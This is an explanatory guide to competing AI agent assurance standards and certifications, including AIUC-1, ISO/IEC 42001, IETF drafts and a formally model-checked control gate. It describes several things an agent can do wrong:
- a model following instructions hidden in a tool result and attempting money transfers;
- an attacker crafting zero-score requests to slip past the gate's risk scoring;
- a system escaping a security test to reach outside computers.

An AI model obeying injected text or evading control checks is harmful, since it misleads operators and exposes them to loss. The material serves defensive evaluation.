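# How regulators and buyers can judge competing private AI assurance standards

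## What AI assurance standards are and who issues them

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, roughly as the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) defines it. An assurance standard is a document stating requirements against which someone can assess an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Companies, consortia, accountancy bodies, international organisations and individuals issue them. Since 2025 several of these issuers have written standards for AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as producing text. For example, an agent may look up an order, accept a customer's complaint and refund the money.

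Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle refunds, and three vendors each offer one with a badge on its website. Vendor A holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Vendor B holds one under AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents owned by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up. Vendor C built its agent to a protocol that one person wrote and posted online. A's badge means that an outside certifier examined how the company manages AI, but not necessarily whether this agent can pay a refund it should not. B's badge means that outside auditors and AIUC examined a particular agent, though perhaps not the version or settings the retailer will get. C's badge means that the company believes its agent follows the protocol, even if nobody outside the company has checked.

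Some vendors hold several credentials. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software for audit and advisory work, announced an AIUC-1 certificate in May, in addition to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on a service company's security and related controls.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain for this field. Conformity assessment is any activity that shows whether a product, process, person, claim or organisation meets stated requirements. It includes testing, inspection, audit, certification and a supplier's own declaration.

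A first-party assessment comes from the supplier, or from a consultant whose work the supplier controls. A second-party assessment comes from the buyer or someone else with a user's interest in the result, which under ISO/IEC's definition includes consumer groups and regulators who enforce product law on the public's behalf. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the result. Independence here means only freedom from someone else's control or authority. Impartiality, which includes freedom from conflicts of interest, is defined separately. A certifier that depends on its clients' fees can therefore still count as a third party, so buyers can infer little about an assessor's incentives from the term "third-party" on a certificate.

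An attestation is a statement, issued after a successful assessment, that the requirements are met. It is called a declaration if it comes from the supplier and a certification if it comes from a third party. ISO/IEC adds that the statement does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee.

In accreditation, an authoritative body formally confirms that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial for a defined task. That authority may come from a government, but under the vocabulary, it can also come from contracts, market acceptance or the owners of private schemes. The audit firm Sensiba, for example, has two accreditations. ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Sensiba is also provisionally accredited as an AIUC-1 auditor, and the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent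 Certification* that the accrediting body is AIUC itself.

A scheme is the set of rules for assessing against a standard. The rules specify what the assessor examines, how, and which requirements apply. The scheme owner writes and maintains these rules and may also run the scheme day to day. A certifier can own the scheme under which it certifies. The scope statement is the part of a certificate or report that identifies which system, version, sites and requirements the assessor covered.

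### From requirement to reliance

Several steps lie between a sentence in a standard and a buyer's decision, and any of them can fail while the others hold. In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The response includes a worked example about the risk that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool.

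The requirement is that the agent use only approved tools and stay within the authority and transaction limits for its task. Some of the evidence comes from the vendor's own set-up: the tool permissions, the limits, the records of tool calls and, in some cases, a rule that a person must approve sensitive actions. The rest comes from a test in which someone tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions and access restricted data. An assessor examines this evidence, and someone then decides whether it is sufficient, given the acceptance criteria, the findings and any retest. The decision produces a mark, such as a certificate or badge, that a buyer relies on. The assessor and the decision-maker can be different bodies. Under AIUC-1, outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

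If the standard has no requirement about refund limits, even a flawless audit against it would not address the retailer's main worry. Where a limit is required, the vendor may hand over a settings file that sets it at 200 dollars while the live agent runs without one, and the assessor may lack the skill to notice. Whoever makes the decision may class a serious finding as minor. The vendor may display a badge earned for one agent beside a different one. Zeltser observes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor has much of the say over what to submit. Even if none of this happens, the retailer may connect the agent to its payment system with wider permissions than anyone tested.

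A certificate can also become outdated. A vendor may replace the underlying model, rewrite the agent's instructions or add a tool, and AIUC lists each of these among the changes that should trigger a reassessment. Repeated assessment to keep a certificate valid is called surveillance, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to designing schemes, places surveillance after the attestation and has separate headings for control over the use of the mark and for complaints. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that contributes to AIUC-1, says the standard involves red-teaming (deliberate attack by testers) every quarter and a review of controls every year. A buyer who sees only the certificate may not know the results of the latest quarterly test, which is why Zeltser advises asking for the most recent retest.

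### Assessing an organisation and assessing a system

An assessor can examine how an organisation manages AI, how a product behaves in tests, what a log records about an agent's past actions, or whether a protocol's design is sound. The choice of what to examine doesn't determine who examines it. For example, a vendor can test its own product, a buyer can read the log, and an outside mathematician can check the design.

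KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, has obtained both common kinds of certification. CFO Dive reports that KPMG received ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which concerns its governance of AI, in November 2025, and later received an AIUC-1 certificate for a single tool, aIQ Capture. The AIUC-1 certificate followed more than 900 technical tests of the tool, including attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. According to the account in CFO Dive, the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. The governance certificate could reassure a buyer of a different KPMG agent, but the test results would not apply directly to that agent.

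The division is less clear within AIUC-1. BSI, a certification body, describes its part of the work in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls, which is close to what a management-system auditor does. Zeltser warns that some requirements in two of the standard's six domains, safety and society, call for judgement and can be met with documents alone. So a buyer holding a certificate for an agent still needs to find out which requirements someone tested and which an auditor checked only through documents.

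Logs matter because neither a well-run organisation nor a good test result shows what an agent did on a particular occasion. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) compares fifteen research papers with nine official documents, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST. It finds that the official documents set out obligations but do not specify where in the running software a check should block a particular action, or what record should prove that the check ran. In the refund case, a company could have an excellent refund policy but no way to show that its agent checked the limit before paying. The paper proposes a minimum set of evidence for every action that changes something in the world, but it illustrates the proposal with one constructed purchasing scenario and reports no new experiments.

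The product a vendor sells also differs from the system a buyer ends up running. Although AIUC sells certification, it urged the Financial Stability Board to tell banks that provider-level certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a specific use is properly configured and controlled. It also wants regulators to distinguish certification, which shows conformity with set criteria, from what it calls deployment-specific assurance, which evaluates the controls around one defined use in its actual setting. On that view, vendor B's certificate gives the retailer a better starting point for its own testing but doesn't replace it.

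### The types on offer in late 2026

Five types of document or service compete for a buyer's attention. They differ mainly in who stands behind them.

- Self-published standards and protocols, which an author or company issues without an outside body's consensus process. The Meniw Protocol appeared in May 2026 as a set of constraints for agents to read before they act, and the Chris Meniw Foundation (2026), in *The Meniw Protocol vs the EU AI Act*, calls it a published framework and not legislation; the Agent Control Protocol, which comes with formal proofs, is another.
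- Private certification schemes, in which the scheme owner sets the requirements and the route to a certificate. AIUC-1 is one, and CIO Influence's *HITRUST Launches AI Security Assessment with Certification* describes another, from a company already known for certifying information security.
- Accountants' reports, in which an accountancy firm gives its conclusion on a company's controls under professional rules. SOC 2 is the familiar American example, and PwC UK offers assurance over clients' AI controls under standards from bodies such as the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.
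- International management-system standards, chiefly ISO/IEC 42001, against which accredited certifiers assess organisations.
- Government guidance, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which a company can follow but for which, as Zeltser notes, there is no direct route to a certificate.

Some offerings combine these types. Future Proof Intelligence's *European AI Agent Certification Standard* (2026) is a self-published text that also promises certification, with scores from 0 to 10 on seven dimensions such as governance and "context integrity". Its publisher is private, and "European" refers to the market it chose. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' body behind SOC 2, partnered with AIUC. Their offering combines the two assessments for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell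 (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, relays the partners' description of it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. HITRUST and PwC were already selling independent reviews of AI, so the claim to be first depends largely on what counts as "comprehensive". The Journal of Accountancy describes the offering as in a pilot phase, with a full launch due in early 2027.

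More issuers are coming. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital agency, is setting up a focus group on keeping AI agents identifiable and under human control, as Constantin (2026) reports in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*.

### Why demand rose

The most obvious reason is that agents take actions. When an agent issues a refund by mistake, the money has already left the account, whereas a reader can discard a wrong answer. Koch and Wellbrock say the question has changed from whether a model answered correctly to whether a system behaved acceptably from start to finish. They cite research in which models that refuse a harmful request in text do not reliably refuse to cause the same harm through a tool, so a vendor cannot assume that a chatbot's test results apply to an agent. Agents also became useful enough to deploy. Success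 on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% in 2026, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index cited by Koch and Wellbrock.

Corporate buyers send their suppliers long security questionnaires, and a recognised certificate lets a vendor answer many of them with one document. Zeltser considers requests from buyers the clearest reason for a vendor to pursue AIUC-1, and adds that an early certificate lets a vendor shape discussions about security even where no buyer has asked for one. The EU AI Act also creates demand for certificates, because it places obligations on the providers and professional users of high-risk systems, and both want something to show a regulator.

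Insurers have also begun to ask questions, though the evidence for this is thinner. EPC Group's *AI insurance readiness evidence package* reports that cyber insurers including Beazley and QBE capped AI-related cover at around 10% of policy limits, while newer specialists insure AI risks only on documented evidence of governance. EPC Group is a consultancy, and its account rests partly on its own meetings with six insurers. Future Proof Intelligence argues that insurers lack a consistent signal and rely on proxies when they write policies, and it offers its own scores as the remedy.

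Many claims about demand for AI assurance come from organizations with a commercial interest in it, including AIUC, which openly declares its interest. The UK government also has a reason to be optimistic, because it wants to promote a domestic industry, but it has counted the firms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that the British AI assurance market had over 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024, and that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. Third-party assurance firms made up a relatively small part of that market.

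## How a document gains the status of a standard

Anyone can put the word "standard" in a title, including ISO and whoever wrote the protocol behind vendor C's badge. Their documents differ in how many people had to agree to the text before publication, and in whether anybody had to answer objections to it. The place of publication is the quickest clue to both.

### The ladder of publication

A page on an author's own website proves only that the author published it, and the author can rewrite it at any time. A public code repository also keeps a history of changes, so a buyer can usually see what the requirements were on the day a vendor claimed to meet them.

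Zenodo, a free research archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, assigns each upload a digital object identifier (DOI), the same kind of permanent reference that journal articles carry. The DOI shows that a particular text existed on a particular date. It also makes the upload look scholarly, though nobody at Zenodo referees it. On arXiv, the preprint server where AI researchers post much of their work, moderators check that a submission is on topic and reads as research, but they do not verify proofs or repeat experiments. New authors generally need an endorsement from an established one.

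The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open community of engineers that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can upload an Internet-Draft to its website, where submission checks cover format and licensing terms. An individual draft's file name usually includes the author's surname, while a working group draft's file name begins with "draft-ietf-". Adoption by a working group is the first step that requires agreement from people other than the author. The group's chairs ask its members whether they want to take on the document. After adoption, the group controls the text and can overrule the original author.

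Some topics are at an earlier stage. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that two existing working groups discussed identifying AI agents at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, as did a "Birds of a Feather" session on tracing what agents do on someone's behalf. The IETF generally uses such sessions to find out whether a topic has enough support to justify a working group.

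When a working group considers its draft finished, the IETF's steering group invites comments from the whole community and then votes. An approved draft becomes a Request for Comments (RFC), a numbered document whose text never changes. Only some RFCs are standards, with the status of Proposed Standard or Internet Standard. Others are Informational or Experimental, and an independent editor can publish RFCs that the IETF has not endorsed.

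A consortium specification shows that the consortium's members agreed to it under their own rules, and those rules vary widely. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) asks for evidence that people have implemented a specification before giving it final approval. A consortium made up of one company and its customers might ask for much less, so the membership list and voting rules matter more than the word "consortium". An ISO/IEC standard ranks highest and shows that national standards bodies from many countries voted for the text.

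A document's place on this ladder shows the level of agreement behind it, not the quality of its requirements. A careful individual can write a better document than a committee. The documents also don't all compete, since two "AI agent standards" may cover different problems. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, writes that new AI groups and specifications seem to appear almost weekly, but she finds less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect.

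### A worked example: the Certisyn draft

In August 2026 Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a Utah company, posted the third version of *AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026), whose title describes it as a "Cryptographic Verification Standard" for the governance of AI agents in regulated industries. The paper sets out a process in which a company makes claims about eight areas, such as its inventory of AI systems, access controls, logs and incident response. Software compares the claims with evidence, and an outside firm issues a record of the result. The firm also puts a hash of the record, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, on a public ledger so that anyone can detect later changes.

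The record assigns each area one of three levels. "Documented" requires at least three months of evidence that policies and basic records exist. "Operational" requires six months of evidence that people use the controls. "Adversarial-ready" requires twelve months and evidence that governance holds up under attack.

The IETF's page for the draft lists it as an individual document with no stream, intended status or responsible director. Its state is "I-D Exists", which means little more than that someone has uploaded it. Hillier requests Informational status in the header, so the document would not become an Internet Standard even if that request succeeded. This version expires on 13 February 2027, six months after its date, although a new version would start another six-month period. Every Internet-Draft carries a notice that it is inappropriate to cite drafts except as "work in progress".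 A vendor can accurately claim to follow this draft, but not to meet an IETF standard.

The reference list includes an example of promotion. An earlier version cited a working group's draft on transparent records for digital supply chains. That draft became RFC 9943 in June 2026, and the August version cites it by that number. Two other entries are Hillier's own individual drafts.

The scoring is a bigger problem for a buyer than the draft's status. According to the abstract, outsiders can reconstruct the records independently, and the text requires that the same claims and evidence always produce the same result. But the draft puts "internal design, scoring methodology, and calibration logic" out of scope, so a second company could not build a verifier from the text and expect it to award the same levels. Nor can a buyer find out how much contrary evidence is needed to defeat a claim. Consistent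 results do not show that the scoring is sound, since a rule that passed every applicant would also be consistent. The hash protects a record from alteration but does not show that the record is true.

The draft also does not identify the "protocol operator", which appoints the firms that issue records, or include the code of conduct and market terms those firms must accept. The overall level is the lowest of the eight "unless otherwise asserted", which leaves room for claiming a higher one.

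Hillier writes that the standard does not address whether AI systems are correct or safe, and that frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 prevail wherever his text conflicts with them. He also bars an issuing firm from verifying AI systems that it installed or operates. In the refund example, even the highest level would mainly show that the retailer's records supported its claims about governance for a year, and would not directly show whether the agent refuses an improper refund.

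Other individual drafts can mislead in similar ways, partly because authors fill in some of the headers themselves. *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) gives "Standards Track" as its intended status, while the IETF's page lists none. Larsson does state at the top that no working group has adopted the draft. *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) has a single author but is headed "Network Working Group", a default label that also appears on Certisyn's draft. Aylward lists legal safe harbour and cheaper insurance among the benefits of certification but names no legislature or insurer that has agreed to provide them. These versions of the two drafts had expiry dates of 5 October and 30 July 2026, so a vendor that cites either one should say whether a newer version has replaced it.

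### What a sound process requires

International trade law contains one widely used test. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges governments to use international standards as a basis for regulation, but, as Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, point out, it leaves them some flexibility over which standard they choose and how they use it. The agreement has no list of approved standards bodies. In 2000 the WTO committee responsible for it adopted six principles for developing an international standard:

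- Transparency: the body publishes its plans and drafts early enough for outsiders to comment in writing.
- Openness: the relevant bodies of all WTO members can take part at every stage, without discrimination.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process does not favour a particular supplier, country or region, and the body tries to reconcile conflicting arguments.
- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard meets a real regulatory or market need, and the body revises it when it becomes outdated.
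- Coherence: the body avoids duplicating or contradicting other international standards.
- Development dimension: the body helps developing countries to participate.

These principles have affected the outcome of a trade dispute. Mexico challenged American rules for "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna and argued that a regional agreement on dolphin conservation had produced the relevant international standard. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, because countries could join that agreement only by invitation. A private AI scheme presented as an international standard would face a similar objection if its owner chose who could take part.

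The United States has its own test in Circular A-119, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget last revised in 2016. The circular directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of standards the government writes for itself, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. To qualify as a voluntary consensus standard, a document must come from a process that is open to interested parties, balances their interests, follows published procedures and offers an impartial route of appeal. The process must also reach consensus, defined as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Owners of patents that the standard depends on must license them free of charge or on reasonable terms. Agencies can still use a private standard that fails this test, but it doesn't get the same preference.

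The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) turns such principles into procedures. It accredits the organisations that write standards, and approves their texts as American National Standards if they follow its rules. To keep the vote balanced, each voter belongs to an interest category, such as producer, user or general interest. Under ANSI's usual criterion, no category should hold more than a third of the seats on the voting body for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard.

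The organisation developing a standard must consider each objection raised in comments, try to resolve it, and tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. If an objection remains unresolved, voters see it with the reply and can change their votes. An objector who believes the organisation broke its procedures can appeal first to the organisation and then to ANSI.

A buyer can ask the operator of a private scheme who voted on the current version, how many of those voters sell products or audits under it, and where to find the written answers to objections. An individual Internet-Draft may have no such records, because its author does not have to respond to anyone.

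### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States and BSI for the United Kingdom. They send experts to committees, but each country has one vote. A joint committee of ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001. The committee's documents move through six main stages.

| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start, and enough of them must promise experts | Up to 12 weeks |
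| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Several months to a year |
| Committee | National bodies on the committee comment, and the experts respond. Some projects skip this stage and others repeat it | 8 to 16 weeks of comments per round |
| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote and comment on a draft international standard | 12 weeks, after about 8 weeks for translation |
| Approval | National bodies vote yes or no on the final text. The committee can skip this vote if the enquiry led to no technical changes | 8 weeks |
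| Publication | Editors prepare and release the standard | A few weeks |

To pass the enquiry and approval votes, a text needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's voting members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it. Between ballots, experts draft the text and settle hundreds of comments, which takes longer than the voting. ISO lets committees choose a timetable of 18, 24 or 36 months and says a standard usually takes about three years. National bodies review a published standard at least every five years.

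ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so its first regular review could come as late as 2028. That wait is tolerable for rules about who in a company is responsible for AI, but it would be far too long for a list of known attacks on agents.

### The case for private standards

Private authors can revise a standard much faster than an ISO committee can. AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter. After a public disclosure that a system had escaped from a security test and reached outside computers, Hillier responded with a new version of the Certisyn draft that requires such tests to be contained. An ISO committee would have needed a proposal and at least one international ballot to make the same change.

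A small group can also recruit people who attack and repair AI agents for a living, without waiting for a national body to nominate them. Use sometimes shows that a private document works. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting AI models to software tools, on its own in November 2024, so the protocol began with little formal standing. Developers at competing companies adopted it before Anthropic gave it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025.

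Official committees have well-known faults. The European committees missed the European Commission's April 2025 deadline for standards to support the EU AI Act. Large companies can pay several employees to attend years of meetings, while a consumer group may struggle to send one person. ISO also charges about 200 Swiss francs for the text of ISO/IEC 42001, whereas anyone can read an RFC or a W3C specification for free.

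Formal votes don't always restrain a powerful company. In December 2006 Ecma International, an industry standards body, submitted Microsoft's roughly 6,000-page format for office documents to ISO and IEC under a fast-track procedure. The format failed its first vote in 2007. Sweden's standards institute had to annul its vote in favour after a company voted more than once and a Microsoft employee had offered business partners incentives to take part. National delegates then had five days to deal with about a thousand comments, and the format passed in 2008. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success. The process did leave a public record of votes, comments and appeals, which critics would not have had if a company had privately decided to publish its own standard.

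Private schemes can share these faults, and their speed creates another. If the requirements change every quarter, two certificates issued a year apart under the same name may cover different things, so a buyer needs the version number. The scheme's owner also has to keep its customers satisfied while it revises the rules. On balance, frequent private revision suits test methods and lists of attacks, which quickly become outdated. Definitions, the division of responsibilities and rules about conflicts of interest change more slowly, so for these it is worth waiting for the wider agreement behind an official standard.

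### From consortium to ISO: SPDX

A specification can start privately and gain official status later. SPDX, a format for listing a piece of software's components and their licences, began in 2010 in a working group under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. The group released version 1.0 in 2011, and companies used and revised the format for about a decade before it became an ISO standard.

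ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology lets approved outside organisations submit a finished public specification directly to an international vote, without going through the drafting stages. The Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, submitted SPDX version 2.2.1 this way when the specification was already in use, and it became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021.

Official status also fixed the text at one version. When the SPDX group released version 3.0 in April 2024, with new fields for AI models and datasets, the ISO standard was still version 2.2.1. A supplier could follow either version and truthfully claim to use SPDX.

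An AI agent standard could take the same route, but its owner would first need clear patent terms, a text stable enough for a vote lasting months, and an organisation that ISO and IEC accept as a submitter. The owner would also have to let national bodies ask for changes, which may not appeal to a company whose business depends on controlling the standard.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

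The US government has chosen to support industry's standards for AI agents instead of writing a binding one. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three lines of work: support for industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, support for open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative opened with a request for information on security, with responses due in March, and a concept paper on identity and authorisation. Comments on the paper were due in April, when sessions on barriers to adoption in particular sectors were also to begin.

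NIST's role is limited. According to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it holds technical meetings and looks for gaps to produce voluntary guidelines meant to inform the standards industry writes. It also plans security evaluations that could help customers compare products.

By early December, NIST had published several related documents, none of which is a standard for certifying an agent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. "Super intelligence" is the government's term here for AI, and the NIST centre that co-wrote the document appears to be the renamed centre behind the initiative. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents,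 so they are of limited use to a retailer buying a refund agent.

Later that month, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST blog series on how to identify agents and control what they may do. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to limit those attacks, with comments open until 18 December. The taxonomy is meant to give other standards a common vocabulary. A vendor that advertises alignment with NIST's work on agents may therefore mean voluntary guidance, a blog post or a draft, so a buyer should ask which.

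## What a formal proof in an agent protocol establishes

A correct formal proof shows that a property holds for a model of the protocol if certain assumptions are true. The model is a simplified description of the system, the property is a statement that should hold for the model, and the assumptions are about whatever the model leaves out. A document's status is little help in judging a claim that its protocol is "formally verified", because who published a proof doesn't affect whether it is correct.

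### Model checking and theorem proving

Suppose the retailer wants to be sure that its agent never refunds an order twice. An engineer could model two refund requests for the same order. For each request, the agent checks whether anyone has already refunded the order, then pays. The property to prove is that the customer receives at most one payment.

A model checker is a program that starts from the model's initial state and follows every possible step until it finds no new states. Here it would find that the agent can check the order for the first request, check it again for the second, and then pay both. It prints this sequence as a counterexample. The engineer can then change the model so that the check and the payment happen as a single step, and run the checker again.

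Many engineers write such models in the language TLA+ and check them with the program TLC. As Zheng and Zhang explain in *AgentRFC* (2026), TLC searches a finite version of the model, so the engineer has to fix the number of agents, requests and so on. If the search finishes without a counterexample, the property holds for a model of that size, but it could still fail in a larger one, for example when a third request is added to a model checked with two. Some properties are invariants, which must hold in every state. Others are temporal and concern a sequence of states, for example that a blocked agent eventually regains access.

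Theorem proving can remove the limit on size. A person writes an argument that covers every case, perhaps with software's help, and a program checks each step. *S-Bus* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating agents that share data, uses model checking for sizes up to four and a separate proof for the abstract algorithm at any size. It leaves a full proof about the running code to future work. It reports that IronFleet, a research system whose proof does cover the running code, took more than ten person-years of proof engineering.

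### The Agent Control Protocol

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, specifies a gate that an agent's request must pass before anything happens. (Several unrelated agent protocols share its abbreviation, ACP.) The gate gives each request a risk score:

RS = min(100, B + F_res + F_ctx + F_hist + F_anom)

The base score B depends on the type of action, and F_res depends on how sensitive the resource is. F_ctx covers circumstances such as an unusual hour, F_hist covers the agent's recent history, and F_anom covers repeated or very frequent requests. For an agent with standard autonomy, the gate approves a score up to 39, sends a score from 40 to 69 to a person, and denies anything higher. A payment has a base score of 35. A "sensitive" account raises the score to 50, so a person must decide, and a "restricted" account raises it to 80, so the gate denies the payment. After three denials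 within ten minutes, the gate blocks all of the agent's requests for a cooldown period.

Fernandez publishes a TLA+ model of this gate. The basic version has two agents, four types of action, three classes of resource and a log of at most five entries. That allows 24 different requests and about 8.3 million possible logs. A sixth entry would raise the number of logs to about 199 million, but the scoring rule would still have only 12 cases, which a person could check by hand. A headline count of states therefore measures the size of the search and is weak evidence of how demanding the properties are.

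An extended version adds cooldowns and a simplified count of repeated requests. With one agent and a log of up to seven entries, TLC generated 5,684,342 states, 3,147,864 of them distinct. It finished in under 48 minutes and found no violations of the 11 invariants or 4 temporal properties it checked.

Some of these properties could hardly have failed. The model approves a request only if its score is below 40, and one invariant checks that every approved request scored 39 or less. Another checks that the same action on the same resource always gets the same score, which Fernandez acknowledges is true by construction in the basic model. Such checks can catch a mistake if someone edits the model later, but they provide little evidence about the design. Other properties are less trivial, such as the temporal property that an agent flooding the gate with requests will eventually have one denied.

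The results for two agents are less complete. In one run with a six-entry log, TLC reported a violation of a temporal property but ran out of memory before printing the counterexample. Fernandez attributes the violation to the small log, which could fill up before either agent made enough requests to count as a flood. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has the counterexample to confirm it.

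He then ran a larger search, with a log of 11 entries, that checked only the invariants. It reached 4,294,930,695 distinct states in 10.5 hours without a violation, and stopped after filling the disk with 584 gigabytes of data. The abstract describes two-agent safety as "verified" at this size, but because the search didn't finish, it shows only that TLC found no violation in the states it reached.

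Fernandez is more careful in the appendix than in the abstract. He writes there that he avoids the phrase "formally verified" and claims only to have model-checked selected properties, in a bounded model and under stated assumptions. A vendor that advertises ACP as formally verified is claiming more than Fernandez does.

### An attacker who knows the scoring formula

ACP publishes its formula, so Fernandez tested what an attacker could do with it. The gate denied seven of 20 ordinary requests and sent another seven to a person. He then replaced them with 20 requests to read public data, each designed to score zero, and the gate approved them all. Each decision was correct under the rules. Fernandez concludes that a gate that judges one request at a time cannot detect this attack.

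His remedy is a monitor that tracks the share of requests the gate escalates or denies. When he replaced the ordinary requests in steps of 25 percentage points over five batches, the monitor raised an alert in the second batch. By the fifth, the share escalated or denied had fallen from 70% to zero.

The experiment is a limited test of security, because the attacker only read public data and stole nothing. The monitor also receives only the gate's decisions, so a day of harmless lookups could trigger it too. To steal money, an attacker has to get a payment through, and a payment from an account that the operator has classed as "public" scores 35, low enough for automatic approval. In another experiment, with stricter limits on repeated requests, each agent got two such payments through before the gate sent the third to a person. The total grew in proportion to the number of agents, so someone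 who controlled ten identities could make 20 payments. The gate's protection therefore depends heavily on how the operator classifies accounts, and no proof about the gate can show that the classification is right.

### Gaps between a proof and a safe deployment

The proof may concern a different property from the one the buyer needs. A limit of 200 dollars on each refund does not prevent fifty refunds. Version 2.0 of ACP's scoring rules, which Fernandez modelled, had a subtler problem of this kind. If an agent made 11 harmless read requests within a minute, the gate added 20 points to its next payment request, which turned a referral to a person into a denial. None of the invariants required the gate to keep unrelated activities separate. Fernandez found the flaw by running the code, corrected it in version 3.0 and confirmed the correction with another experiment, but left model checking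 of the corrected rules to future work.

A proof's assumption may be false on the buyer's system. ACP guarantees that a check and its consequences happen as one step only if the database handles simultaneous requests as if they came one after another. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, defaults to a weaker setting that lets two checks read the same old record, as in the double refund above.

The model used in a formal proof may leave out something important. ACP's model omits F_ctx and F_hist, two of the five terms in the score, and reduces F_anom to only a count that never expires. Fernandez lists these omissions and relies on tests to check the full formula.

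The code may also differ from the model. ACP comes with 73 signed test cases and five multi-step scenarios, which can reveal differences but cannot rule them out. Implementers must publish the level of conformance they have reached, but they declare that level themselves. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that it has declared its product ACP conformant and that TLC checked the ACP model, even if nobody outside the company has compared the product with the model.

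An agent's actions may bypass the gate. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes proofs that a skill, a package of instructions and scripts for an agent, uses only the capabilities it declares. The method assumes that the software running the agent can intercept every tool call before it takes effect. If the retailer's agent can also log in to the payment company's website through a browser, a proof about its refund tool does not cover refunds made there. A skill that declares every capability, including ones it doesn't need, would also pass, so a buyer has to read the declaration as well as the proof.

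*ERC*, a proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, would have agents publicly register a proof for each cycle of activity, so that others could verify their compliance without trusting their owners. A solver, a program that tests whether logical formulas can be true, would check each proof. It can confirm that the recorded values satisfy the formulas but, like the hash in the Certisyn draft, it cannot show that the record is true or complete.

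Neither ACP nor Metere's method models how the language model chooses the agent's actions. Metere treats the language model as an adversary that might request anything, which is a sensible way to prove limits on what the agent can do. But the proof does not show that the agent will choose well within those limits. For example, an agent with permission to issue refunds could still refund 50 dollars to the wrong customer.

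ACP likewise puts prompt injection inside the language model out of scope. Fernandez ran one short demonstration with DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small open model, in which a weather tool returned hidden instructions to transfer money. The model followed them twice, and the gate denied both transfers. The gate then denied a legitimate $50 transfer because the demonstration classed every transfer as restricted, and this third denial locked the agent for five minutes. So the gate can stop a manipulated agent from doing something the rules forbid, but it would have approved an action with a low score if the hidden instructions had called for one.

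### What happened to software with proofs

The strongest proofs go much further than ACP's model. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs separate. Its proofs cover the C code and, for some processors, the binary code. According to the seL4 project, the proofs rule out whole classes of common programming errors, such as buffer overflows, but users may still expect behaviour that the proved properties do not cover.

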